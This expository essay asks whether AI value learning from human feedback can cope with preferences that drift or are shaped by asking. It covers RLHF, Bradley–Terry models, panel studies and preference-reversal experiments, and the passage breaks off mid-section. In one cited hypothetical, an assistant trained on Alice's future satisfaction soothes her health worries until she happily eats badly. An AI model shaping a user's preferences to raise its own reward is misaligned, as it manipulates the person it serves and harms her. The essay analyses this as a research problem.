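# Can Human Values Be Learned from Feedback That Changes Them?

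## What does it mean to learn values from feedback?

Value learning is the attempt to infer what people want from their choices, ratings and corrections, so that an AI system can act on it. It is appealing because nobody can write down in advance everything a person cares about, but most people can say which of two results they prefer. Most methods assume that the wants behind these answers already exist and stay the same while the system learns them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) question that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, using a simple example. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any future requests she makes for unhealthy food. Later, she tells the assistant to disregard those instructions and order fast food.

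Alice gave both instructions, and both are clear. An assistant that follows the latest one abandons what she asked it to guard, but holding to the earlier one means overruling an adult about her own dinner.

A value is a general and relatively lasting standard of what matters that guides many choices. Alice's concern for her health, for example, bears on food, sleep and medical check-ups. A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another at a given time, such as a burger over a salad this evening. Feedback is any response that a learner treats as evidence of what a person wants, so both of Alice's instructions count, as would a rating or a passing comment. A reward function is a rule that scores outcomes or actions by how well they satisfy a person, and value-learning systems are usually designed to recover one. A preference is endogenous when the process meant to satisfy or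 measure it also shapes it. Alice's wish for a burger would be endogenous if months of soothing talk from the assistant had stopped her worrying about her diet.

In practice, values and preferences are hard to separate. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that "human values" is a notoriously imprecise term, and one prominent response is to define values through preferences. This approach comes from economics, where a person's choices supposedly reveal what she prefers, and a single number, called utility, expresses how strongly she prefers it. Its great merit is that anyone can observe a choice. But choosing one burger is weak evidence of a standard that governs years of eating, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people form their preferences from values and reasons.

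How much this matters depends on the aim, and everyday training aims for far less than the most ambitious version of value learning. The online essay *What is ambitious value learning?* describes that version as learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour. The function would capture what humans care about, so that a system maximising it could make the world better for people than they could themselves.

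### Learning from comparisons

In the most widely used method, people compare examples of a system's behavior. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) developed it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, using simulated robots and Atari games. A person may recognize a good backflip without knowing how to write a formula for one.

Contractors watched pairs of clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and marked the one they preferred, typically in three to five seconds. They could also call a pair equal or decline to compare it. The researchers then fitted a reward model, a neural network that gives each clip a score, so that differences in score predicted the contractors' choices as well as possible. The system then practised by reinforcement learning, using trial and error to get high scores from the reward model. The reward model provided the scores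 because a human could not sit through hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. In these experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. A team of 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's outputs, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. Reinforcement learning then trained the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. Evaluators preferred the outputs of a resulting model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues say the procedure aligns a model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not with any broader notion of human values. The method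 became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that it is now one part of a longer process that also includes imitation of sample answers and training on tasks whose results a program can check.

Getting from choices to scores takes a rule that connects the two. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025), the most common assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Let uA be the utility of option A for a person, and uB the utility of option B. Then the probability that she picks A is

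P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uA − uB)))

The probability that she picks A depends only on the gap between the utilities. It is one half when there is no gap and approaches 1 as the gap grows in A's favour. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other. Fitting the model means finding the utilities that make the recorded choices most probable. If a person compares the same pair ten times and picks A six times, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 6/4, or about 0.4.

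With a gap of 0.4, exp(−0.4) is about 0.67, so the person in the example has a 1/1.67, or 60%, chance of choosing A. If she is asked twice, nothing about her changes, and her second answer does not depend on her first, she picks A and then B with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and B and then A with the same probability. Her two answers therefore differ 48% of the time, even though her values are fixed.

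The stronger the preference, the more evidence such a reversal gives that the person's utilities changed. Someone whose utilities swapped between the two occasions, so that B now leads by 0.4, would reverse her answer 52% of the time, compared with 48% if her utilities had stayed fixed. One reversal is therefore almost no evidence of a change. With a gap of 3, a person with fixed values chooses A about 95% of the time and reverses herself on only 9% of occasions, while one whose utilities swapped would do so on 91%. A reversal then favours change by about ten to one. Alice's case looks more like this one, since people rarely ask for a standing ban on their own future requests when the options are nearly tied.

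Real raters often reverse themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a study in which people chose between two chatbot answers to their own queries, one written with access to personal memories and one without. Ten participants came back three days later and judged the same pairs again with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. Agreement was higher where the original preference had been strong (73.9%) than where it had been slight (58.6%), as Bradley–Terry predicts, but with ten people that difference could be luck. Ignoring ties, a person who chose her favourite with a constant probability of 0.8 would also agree with herself 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The reversals could therefore have occurred without anyone's preferences changing, or because a few participants did change their minds, and the 75 pairs are not enough to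 tell which.

Newer methods change the technique more than the underlying assumption. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes reward models that write a critique of an answer before scoring it. Most of this work still assumes, as *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) spells out, that the recorded preferences come from a "ground-truth" reward function that nobody can observe. Noise may make this function harder to infer, but the function itself is assumed to stay fixed.

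### Four causes of a changed answer

Suppose a person gives one answer in March and the opposite one in June. The difference could come from noise, a new factual belief, a different context or wording, or a changed value.

Engineers consider noise first as a cause. Christiano and colleagues allowed for a 10% chance that a contractor answers at random, because people make mistakes even when one option is plainly better. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes giving annotators the same item twice and tying their contract to how often their two answers match. That is a sensible guard against careless work, but an annotator who honestly changed their mind would look careless too. Some noisy answers reflect no preference at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found an annotator who had rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out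 of 100 on three occasions. They call such an answer a non-attitude, meaning the person has no opinion on the matter. The Bradley–Terry model can't distinguish someone with no opinion from someone who has weighed both options and found them equal, because each chooses A half the time.

A new belief can change a person's choice without changing their values. If Alice's doctor tells her that the tests were wrong and her diet is harmless, she may order the burger and still care about her health as much as before. Carroll and colleagues think it strange to count this as a change in her reward function. But they observe that current methods mix beliefs, moods and biases into what they learn, so they can wrongly infer that a poor chess player wants to lose.

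Context covers the circumstances of the choice, including how the question is worded. A person who has just eaten breakfast does not want another, but her values have not changed. Wording can have more surprising effects. Ghafouri and colleagues looked at pairs of prompts that they judged equivalent in meaning and that the same annotators had rated for harmfulness from 0 to 100. In 16.7% of 281 cases, the two ratings were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise its output by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute such differences to surface wording. But a layperson may not have realised that the second request describes something dangerous, in which case the cause was a belief. The ratings alone are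 not enough to tell which explanation is right.

The remaining explanation is a changed value, which is identified partly by ruling out the other causes. If Alice now cares less about a long life and more about pleasure, the change should affect more than her choice of burger. It should also appear in skipped check-ups, in what she advises her friends, and in how she answers when the facts and phrasing stay the same. One reversed order cannot show this wider change. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted 44 cases in which an annotator's ratings of identical material differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 25 to non-attitudes, 14 to preferences formed on the spot, 4 to measurement faults and 1 to a genuine but unsettled preference. Their scheme has no category for annotators who have changed their minds. It also uses an item's content to distinguish non-attitudes from preferences formed on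 the spot, so inconsistent ratings of a greeting count as non-attitudes more or less by definition.

### When the question changes the answer

Asking can itself be one of the causes. Suppose the assistant asks Alice whether she would give up a year of life to eat as she pleases. She may never have weighed the two. To answer, she has to bring some considerations to mind and leave others out, and the question influences which ones. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the resulting target as "partially formed by the asking". If the effect ends with her answer, it belongs with the effects of context and wording. If Alice remembers what she said, comes to think of herself as someone who puts pleasure first and chooses accordingly next month, then the question changed the values it was meant to measure. Her answers alone would not reveal this, because they don't show what she would have wanted had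 nobody asked. Detecting the change would require a comparison with similar people who never got the question.

In value learning, the system that measures people's values often also supplies the options they judge. Christiano and colleagues drew their clips from the system's current behaviour and picked the pairs on which their reward predictors disagreed most. Two-second clips of a simulated robot are unlikely to change anyone's values, but an assistant that talks to Alice every day could. In Carroll and colleagues' second version of the case, developers train the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health raises it more than encouraging good habits does. Alice ends up eating badly but truly satisfied, so her later feedback is sincere even though the assistant helped to produce it.

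### Stability, identifiability and authority

Whether a system can learn values from feedback like Alice's turns on three questions, which are easy to run together.

One question is how much values change over time, which has to be settled by evidence. If they change very little over the years in which a system serves someone, a fixed target may be a fair approximation even though individual answers vary. If they change a great deal, better data will not fix the method. In the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*, a reader objected that different life experiences make a different person with different values. The essay's author conceded that anyone who believes this has a really good reason to think the search for a true human utility function "is doomed".

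Identifiability here means whether change can be distinguished from noise in the data. The person who picked A six times out of ten may have had a steady 60% leaning towards A, or she may have always wanted A for the first six rounds and always wanted B for the last four. Bradley–Terry fits the same gap of 0.4 to both histories, because it pools the choices and ignores their order. Dates would help, since six As and four Bs in random order would have all the As first only once in 210 times. But dates would not show whether a belief, a context or a value had shifted after the sixth round. Strength of preference is also hard to identify, because a weak preference in a careful person and a strong one in a careless person can produce the same 60%. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a more extreme result by Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that even a bias towards simpler explanations cannot rule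 out that people act so as to frustrate their own preferences. Inferring what people want from their behaviour therefore requires some assumption about how they err.

One response is to model the errors in more detail, with separate settings for each annotator and each item. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist but doubt that they suffice, because the less consistent half of their annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. This is a problem for any method that treats errors as symmetric. Part of the gap may come from the scale, however, since the ratings of someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 have little room to vary.

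The remaining question is authority, or which values should count. Suppose the assistant had a perfect record showing that Alice valued her health above her pleasures in March, had reversed the order by June, and was never confused or careless. The record would settle stability and identifiability for her, but not whether the assistant should order the food. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single "true reward function" covers all of a person's successive selves. The assistant also cannot simply follow Alice's most recent instruction, because she originally asked it not to.

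## How stable are people's values over time?

Before choosing between Alice's values in March and her values in June, it helps to know how often people change that much. Psychologists and sociologists study this with panel surveys, asking the same people the same questions months or years apart. Their findings depend a good deal on how they define stability.

Suppose three people rate the importance of security from 1 to 6 and answer 2, 3 and 4. Five years later they answer 3, 4 and 5. The average has risen by a point, but the differences between the people haven't changed, so the correlation between the two sets of scores is 1. Psychologists call this correlation rank-order stability. If the three had answered 4, 3 and 2 the second time, the average would have stayed the same and the correlation would have been −1. Neither figure measures how one person ranks security against her other values.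 All three could keep their order on security and still come to value pleasure above it, if their pleasure scores rose by more. Researchers measure this by correlating each person's full set of value scores with her earlier set, and call the result profile stability.

An assistant that serves Alice needs to know about her profile, because what she chooses for dinner depends on how she weighs health against pleasure, and hardly at all on whether she cares about health more than her neighbours do. But large panel studies mostly report rank-order correlations and averages.

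### What panel studies find

Much of this research builds on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory arranges ten basic values in order around a circle: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (care for people one knows) and universalism (concern for everyone and for nature). Neighbouring values serve related ends, so pursuing a promotion can satisfy both achievement and power. Values on opposite sides conflict, since the same promotion may leave less time for helping a friend. Schwartz groups the values into two opposing pairs, openness to change versus conservation and self-enhancement versus self-transcendence.

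The circle also implies that when one value gains importance, its neighbours should gain too and the opposite values should lose. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* reports this pattern among adolescents, using a later version of the theory with 19 narrower values. Their rank-order correlations over three years ranged from 0.30, for freedom to choose one's own actions, to 0.56, for obeying rules. Profile stability averaged 0.66, but it fell to 0.45 once the researchers removed the ordering that most adolescents share. The higher figure partly reflects that shared ordering, so a teenager can look stable on it even if the ways she differs from her peers have changed.

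Young adults' values seem to change less than adolescents' do. *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, 2016) reports on 270 people aged 20 to 28 who were questioned three times, four years apart. The rank-order correlations of the ten values averaged 0.69 over the first interval and 0.77 over the second. If scores follow a bell curve, any two respondents had about a 26% chance of swapping places on a given value over the first four years and about a 22% chance over the next four. Some of those swaps will be due to measurement error. The correlations are higher than those for adolescents, but this doesn't prove that values settle between adolescence and the late twenties, because questionnaires for narrower values may be noisier.

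The best sample of older people comes from New Zealand. In *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016) followed a national probability sample of 3,962 people aged 25 to 75 for three years. They found that value priorities were highly stable, except that among women the stability of conservation values peaked at age 50 and then declined.

Three years is a short time, though, and *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* notes that most panels of adults have lasted no longer than that, often with convenience samples. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, used two long-running German panels, one of 1,209 highly educated peace activists and the other representative of the population. They concluded that values keep developing in adulthood, but more slowly than earlier in life.

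People's average values also change. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* summarises a review by Schwartz, which found that older people put more weight on conservation and self-transcendence and less on openness and self-enhancement. But surveys taken at a single date can't separate the effects of ageing from those of generation, since people now aged 70 also grew up in different conditions from people now aged 30. Schwartz attributes value change in adults to physical decline, events such as war or economic crisis, and turning points such as marriage, parenthood or retirement.

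### Telling change from noise

A correlation below 1 between two rounds of answers may mean that people's values changed or that the questionnaire measured them badly, and two rounds of data aren't enough to tell which. The observed correlation is R × S, where R is the questionnaire's reliability (the share of the variation in answers that comes from real differences between people) and S is the correlation between people's true scores in the two rounds. An observed correlation of 0.60 could mean that nobody's values changed and R is 0.60, or that the questionnaire is perfectly reliable and S is 0.60.

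A third round breaks the tie. Valera, in *Two Path Analytic Models of Test-Retest Reliability*, sets out the method, which the sociologist David Heise published in 1969. Write r12 for the observed correlation between rounds 1 and 2, and so on:

r12 = R × S12

r23 = R × S23

r13 = R × S12 × S23

Multiplying the first two lines and dividing by the third gives the reliability, R = r12 × r23 / r13. If r12 and r23 are both 0.60 and r13 is 0.48, reliability is 0.60 × 0.60 / 0.48 = 0.75, and true stability per interval is 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80. The method works because noise lowers a correlation by the same factor however long the gap is, while real change lowers it more over longer gaps.

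| What lowers the correlations | Reliability | True stability per interval | Neighbouring rounds | First to third round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Change only | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.48 |

The same reasoning can be used to estimate true stability from the figures in Vecchione and colleagues. If we treat their two averages as the correlations for a single value, reliability must be at least 0.77, the higher of the two, because true stability cannot exceed 1. True stability was therefore between 0.69 and 0.90 over the first four years, and between 0.77 and 1 over the next four. These ranges are consistent with either a lot of real change or very little.

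The method assumes that the questionnaire is equally reliable in every round, although a later variant assumes equal amounts of error instead. It also assumes that errors in one round are unrelated to errors in another, which fails if people remember their earlier answers. Memory probably fades with time, so it would raise the correlations between neighbouring rounds more than the one across the long gap, and the formula would then overstate both the questionnaire's reliability and the amount of real change. Finally, the method assumes that only a person's latest true score affects her next one, so nothing pulls her back towards an older position.

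*Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* (1999) found that small departures from that last assumption can bias the results badly, and that the estimates can vary widely from sample to sample. In the example, a long-gap correlation of 0.43 would have given a reliability of 0.84, while 0.53 would have given 0.68. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size in a panel of 270. With only 30 high-school students, Valera got a stability estimate above 1, which is impossible for a correlation.

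A model can also fit the data very well and still mislead. Hargens, Reskin and Allison (1976), in *Problems in Estimating Measurement Error From Panel Data*, applied a four-round version to the number of articles that 240 chemists published each year. It fit extremely well, and implied that chemists' relative output was almost perfectly stable from year to year (0.947) and that over a third of the variation in the counts was error. Hargens and colleagues didn't believe that an index could miscount articles so badly, so they used a second index to check. They came to prefer a model in which each chemist has a fairly steady propensity to publish and actual output varies around it. On that model, the counts were about 94% reliable, and the true year-to-year correlation in output was only about 0.64.

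Most of what the original model had treated as error was real but temporary variation. The same could happen with values. If Alice truly cared less about her health during one miserable month and then recovered, the three-round formula would count that change as noise. Goodness of fit can't always distinguish temporary change from error. Hargens and colleagues' preferred model fitted exactly as well as a rival in which the two indexes had nearly the same errors, so they chose between the models using their knowledge of how indexes and chemists work.

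### Settled dispositions or lasting change

Sociologists have asked a related question about a much wider range of opinions and habits. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compare two accounts of how people's answers change between interviews. In the first, people have settled dispositions, so events may shift an answer for a while, but it returns to the same baseline. In the second, people update, and each change becomes the starting point for the next. The accounts lead to different predictions about a person who changes her answer between the first and second interviews. If she has updated, her second answer predicts her third better than her first does, whereas if she has a settled disposition, both predict it equally well.

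Kiley and Vaisey turn this into an equation for the expected third answer:

third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

Here α is a constant, β measures how predictable people are overall, and φ is the share of the prediction that comes from the more recent answer. Settled dispositions give a φ of 0.5, and pure updating without noise gives 1. They fitted the equation to 183 items from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, using panels of people interviewed three times over four years between 2006 and 2014. They found no evidence of updating on 75 of the items, and most values of φ fell between 0.5 and 0.6.

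One item asked whether a woman pregnant from rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first two interviews. If all of those changes had been temporary or mistaken, about half of the 257, or 129, would have kept the new answer in the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey take the surplus of 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, as their evidence of lasting change. That count is probably too low, because some people who really changed were already among the expected 129. If everyone with a real change kept the new answer and half of the others did so by chance, about 37 people really changed, which is still under 2% of the sample in two years.

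The exceptions included all six items on gay rights, which showed lasting change at a time when party leaders were changing their positions on the issue. Changes in church attendance and party membership also tended to last, perhaps because a congregation or a public registration makes the new habit harder to drop. Of the 108 items with some updating, 22 showed a fairly consistent difference by age, and on most of those, people under about 30 changed more. Confidence in the executive branch of government showed the most updating, but the presidency changed hands between interviews, so people were judging a different administration and may have been using the same standards.

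Kiley and Vaisey warn that noise pushes φ towards 0.5, and the effect is large. In the worked example above, where reliability is 0.75 and no change reverts to a baseline, φ would come out at about 0.72. With a noisier question, of reliability 0.5, and a true stability of 0.9 per interval, it would be 0.57, which is well within the range of most items in the survey. So a low φ is compatible with slow change that lasts. A correlation of 0.9 every two years looks like near-perfect stability in a four-year panel, but if the changes compound for twenty years the correlation falls to 0.35. (If people keep returning to a baseline, it will stay roughly where it was.)

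Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, argues that researchers using short panels concluded too quickly that adults rarely change, and that longer panels find changes after major life transitions. His model, which he applied to six long-running panels, combines an early imprint with the possibility of change throughout life. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* attributes the disagreement to researchers asking whether people change instead of how much. The amount matters for value learning because a system that relies on a month of feedback can probably ignore this drift, but one that relies on feedback from twenty years ago cannot.

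### Moral judgements over two weeks

Feedback to AI systems usually consists of particular choices, which could be far less steady than the values behind them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking participants which of two hypothetical patients should have priority for a kidney. Each patient was described by eight features, including number of dependent children, years of life a transplant would add, time on the waiting list, past violent crimes and drinking before diagnosis.

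The researchers invited people to five sessions with up to three days between them. The results cover the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Each session had 60 comparisons. The same six appeared twice in every session, with the features and the patients in a new order so that people would not recognise them. In the easiest of the six, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the hardest, four features favoured each patient.

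When participants saw the same comparison repeatedly, they departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. They were least consistent on comparisons with many trade-offs. At their least consistent, they contradicted themselves about as often as the ten people who judged the same chatbot answers twice.

To see whether people's principles changed as well as their answers, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session. The model estimates how much weight the person gives each feature, and these weights are closer to values than any single choice is. The longer the time between two sessions, the less similar the person's two models were, though the relationship was weak (a correlation of −0.12). Some of the difference would appear even if the person hadn't changed, because 60 inconsistent answers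 will produce slightly different weights each time.

The researchers then divided participants at the median on both measures:

- 147 people had steady answers and steady models. Over the sessions they leaned more and more on the one feature they cared about most.
- 49 had steady answers but changing models. They simplified in the same way, from a more complicated starting point.
- 55 had unsteady answers but steady models. They went on weighing many features and altered the weights little.
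- 153 were unsteady on both. They used the most features of all and kept changing how much each one counted.

Unsteady people's choices were harder to predict. When the researchers used a small neural network to train a Bradley–Terry model on each participant's own choices, the error rate was 0.16 higher in the group of 153 than in the group of 147. The gap was only 0.05 for a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices together, but that model made more errors in every group. Noise alone could explain the higher error rate. But when Keswani and colleagues trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones, errors in the least steady group rose with the number of questions since training in three of four cases. Noise at a constant level would not cause that rise, although growing carelessness would.

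Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell moral revision from fatigue. The people who ended up relying on one feature may have got tired of reading eight lines about each patient and looked for a shortcut, in which case an AI system should learn from their earlier, fuller judgements. Or they may have worked out through practice what they thought mattered most, in which case the later judgements are better. Either explanation would lead to the same choices. The group that kept changing its weights is also hard to interpret, because its members may not yet have formed a view, or may have thought every case deserved fresh consideration. Keswani and colleagues conclude that a learner needs people's reasons as well as their choices. Reasons would help, although people who take shortcuts can be good at justifying them afterwards.

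The experiment's short time span limits what it can reveal about values. It ran for two weeks at most, and participants who finished all five sessions took a little over eight days on average (about 201 hours). That is too short to show how values change when people become parents, lose a job or spend years waiting for a kidney. The participants were also laypeople judging invented patients. But the experiment does show that a good deal of instability appears within days, long before the slow changes in the German panels could have any effect.

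### Is there a fixed core?

All this evidence is compatible with the view that people's basic preferences don't change, which the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker defended in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977). They argued that people want goods for what they can produce from them with their time, skill and experience, and that the skill and experience change while the basic preferences stay the same. Their best-known example is music. A person who listens to a lot of music learns to hear more in it, so each hour brings her more enjoyment and she chooses to listen more. An observer would say that she has acquired a taste for music. On Stigler and Becker's account, she wanted musical enjoyment just as much at the start and has become better at producing it.

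This view is appealing because it can be tested. If skill is what matters, a good course in listening should have the same effect as years of concerts. "Her tastes changed", by contrast, can explain any behaviour, so it explains very little. The view would also be good news for value learning, because a system could then look for one lasting reward function underneath a person's shifting choices.

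The economist Samuel Bowles argued in *Endogenous Preferences* (1998) that markets, workplaces and other institutions shape what people want as well as what they can get. He drew partly on research by the sociologist Melvin Kohn, who found that people whose jobs let them direct their own work tend to value self-direction more, including in their children. Stigler and Becker could reply that such jobs teach people to act independently, which makes independence more rewarding, and that parents may want to prepare their children for similar jobs. To decide between the accounts, researchers would have to find people who no longer benefit from the value, such as retired workers, and see whether they still want self-direction for other people's children. The items on gay rights are also hard to explain by skills, because it is hard to name a skill that millions of heterosexual Americans acquired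 between 2006 and 2014 that would make them favour same-sex marriage, although new experience, such as a friend coming out, might have that effect.

If "experience" can mean anything that has happened to a person, the fixed core fits every possible history. Suppose Alice ranks health above pleasure in March and pleasure above health in June. A single function can produce both rankings if its inputs are her options and a number s that stands for her experience so far. It ranks health first when s is 1, in March, and pleasure first when s is 2, in June. The function itself never changes, but such a function exists for any pair of rankings, so its fit is no evidence that it describes anything in Alice. The theory can be tested only when researchers measure skill and experience separately from the choices they are trying to explain.

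A more modest kind of core is easier to defend. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes preferences as layered, with short-term wants, practical goals, longer commitments and relatively persistent abstract values. This fits the contrast between the panels and the kidney experiment reasonably well, although neither measured both the values and the daily choices of the same people over the same years. Persistent values also don't determine many specific choices, since two people who both value security may disagree about almost every kidney allocation.

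Even if Stigler and Becker's version were true, it would not give a value learner a fixed target, because Alice's choices would still depend on her skills and experience. An assistant that talks to her every day supplies some of that experience.

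## Does asking for a preference help create it?

If an assistant asks Alice whether she wants the burger or the salad, she will probably answer at once, but she may not have had a preference before being asked. According to the theory of preference construction, people often form a preference while answering, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), repeats a joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks the research on preferences fits the third umpire best. If people also form preferences this way when they give feedback to AI systems, what a system learns will depend partly on how it asks.

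### Choosing and pricing

Much of the evidence comes from gambles, because researchers can state a gamble in one line and calculate what it pays on average. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used pairs like this one:

- Bet P: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- Bet $: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

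Bet P pays 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1 = $3.95 on average, and Bet $ pays 0.33 × 16 − 0.67 × 2 = $3.94. The main difference is that Bet P offers a near-certain small win, while Bet $ offers a less likely but larger one.

In the first experiment, 173 students chose one bet from each of six such pairs. About an hour later, they imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. If both answers came from one stored preference, the students should have put the higher price on the bet they had chosen. But 127 students (73%) put the higher price on the $ bet in every pair where they had chosen the P bet.

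Random error would produce reversals in both directions, but almost all of these went one way. Students chose the P bet and priced the $ bet higher 42.5% of the time, and did the opposite 3.1% of the time. Lichtenstein and Slovic tried to fit a model in which people have the same true favourite in both tasks and sometimes slip. To match the data, the probability of truly preferring the P bet, multiplied by the probability of truly preferring the $ bet, had to be 0.295. Two probabilities that add up to 1 can't have a product above 0.25, so the model fails whatever the error rates. It assumes that people slip equally often whichever bet they truly prefer. The model could fit the data if people who prefer the P bet slip more often when naming prices, but then something about pricing is pushing their answers in one direction, which is what Lichtenstein and Slovic believe.

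They suggest that a person pricing a bet starts from the amount she could win and adjusts downwards, usually too little. For the $ bet above she would start at $16, and for the P bet at $4, which is already close to what the bet is worth. A person choosing between two bets has no such starting point. In the first experiment, selling prices for the $ bets averaged $3.56 more than the bets were worth, while those for the P bets averaged 7 cents less. A second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this account. The size of the possible losses affected only people's choices, and the size of the possible wins affected only their prices. That experiment asked for buying prices, which for the $ bets were much lower than the selling prices in the first. Reversals were less common, but 46 of 66 participants still reversed more often in the predicted direction than in the other.

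A later experiment, which Slovic describes, tested whether people's preferences are circular, so that they prefer one bet to another, the other bet to some sum of money, and that sum to the first bet. Only about 10% of reversals fitted this pattern. In the other 90%, the way the question was asked changed which bet people ranked higher, mostly because they overpriced the long shot. Reversals also fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners instead of money. This makes sense if asking for a price in dollars draws attention to dollar amounts.

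The problem also occurs outside gambling. Slovic reports a study of two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When people chose between the programmes, 67% took the one that saved more lives. Other people were given the same programmes with one figure missing and asked to fill it in to make the two equally good. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. In another study, 41% of participants chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher money value on the computer.

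A reward model trained on the students' choices would tend to score the P bets higher, while one trained on their prices would tend to score the $ bets higher. Either model might predict new answers of the kind it was trained on very well, so good predictions would not show which model had learned what the students wanted.

### Can practice uncover a stable preference?

Perhaps the students had stable preferences but little reason to work them out for an imaginary bet. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's third experiment, 14 students played for real money on a roulette wheel and considered every choice and price three times. The experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before they gave the final one, and explained why their best strategy was to state what each bet was really worth to them. Six of the 14 still reversed every time they chose the P bet, and five did so sometimes.

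The experimenter then interviewed the 11 who had reversed and pressed them to change their answers. Six did after a little persuasion, three did only after seeing how someone could use their answers to take their money, and two refused.

Lichtenstein and Slovic also released a transcript of one interview. The student preferred a near-certain win of 400 points to an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600, but he priced the first bet at 400 and the second at 550. The experimenter proposed selling him the long shot for 550 points, swapping it for the safe bet he liked better, and buying the safe bet back for 401. That would leave him with no bets and 149 fewer points, and the experimenter could start again. The student saw the problem but couldn't find a solution he believed in. Pricing the long shot below 400 seemed wrong to him, and he knew he would not be happier playing it than the safe bet.

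Slovic recounts that in 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit these results as applied to economics. They added incentives, let people say they were indifferent, and ran the experiment themselves in case psychologists made participants behave oddly, but the reversals persisted. Plott later argued for what he called the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). Sugden (2024) explains in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* that, under this hypothesis, people have coherent preferences but may not act on them in unfamiliar tasks. With enough practice and good enough incentives, they discover what their preferences are.

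If Plott is right, a developer could pay raters well, let them practise, and throw away their early answers. Some evidence supports him. Slovic reports that two teams finally eliminated reversals in market experiments that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. But Sugden says he and his colleagues often found that violations of standard choice theory persisted after repeated, paid experience, sometimes in markets.

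The market results are also hard to interpret, because penalties for inconsistency give people a reason to be consistent regardless of what they want. The student in the transcript could have avoided the penalty by lowering his price for the long shot or by choosing to play it. Either change would have made him look rational, but he thought both would misrepresent him.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman objected more broadly that Plott treated rational choices as needing no explanation and used psychology only to explain mistakes. Kahneman compared this to a science of vision that explained illusions and took accurate sight for granted. People overestimate distances in fog, for example, because they use blur as a sign of distance, and they use the same sign on clear days when they judge correctly. Likewise, people may start from the prize when they price any gamble, including the gambles they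 price sensibly. A sensible price would then not be evidence that they had consulted a stored preference.

Kahneman did believe that people can sometimes tell which of two conflicting answers is better. In emails to Sugden, he recalled asking people whether they would buy a new ticket after losing one, and whether they would still buy a ticket after losing its price in cash. Those who considered the lost ticket first often said no, then switched to yes when they considered the cash. Those who considered the cash first said yes to both. But when he showed people their conflicting answers to a problem worded once as lives saved and once as lives lost, neither answer seemed truer to them. These were informal observations, but they suggest that Plott could be right about some questions and wrong about others.

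### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

If practice uncovers an existing preference, people who start from different places should end up with similar answers, but if it creates the preference, the starting point may have a lasting effect on their answers. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, gave people starting points that were clearly irrelevant.

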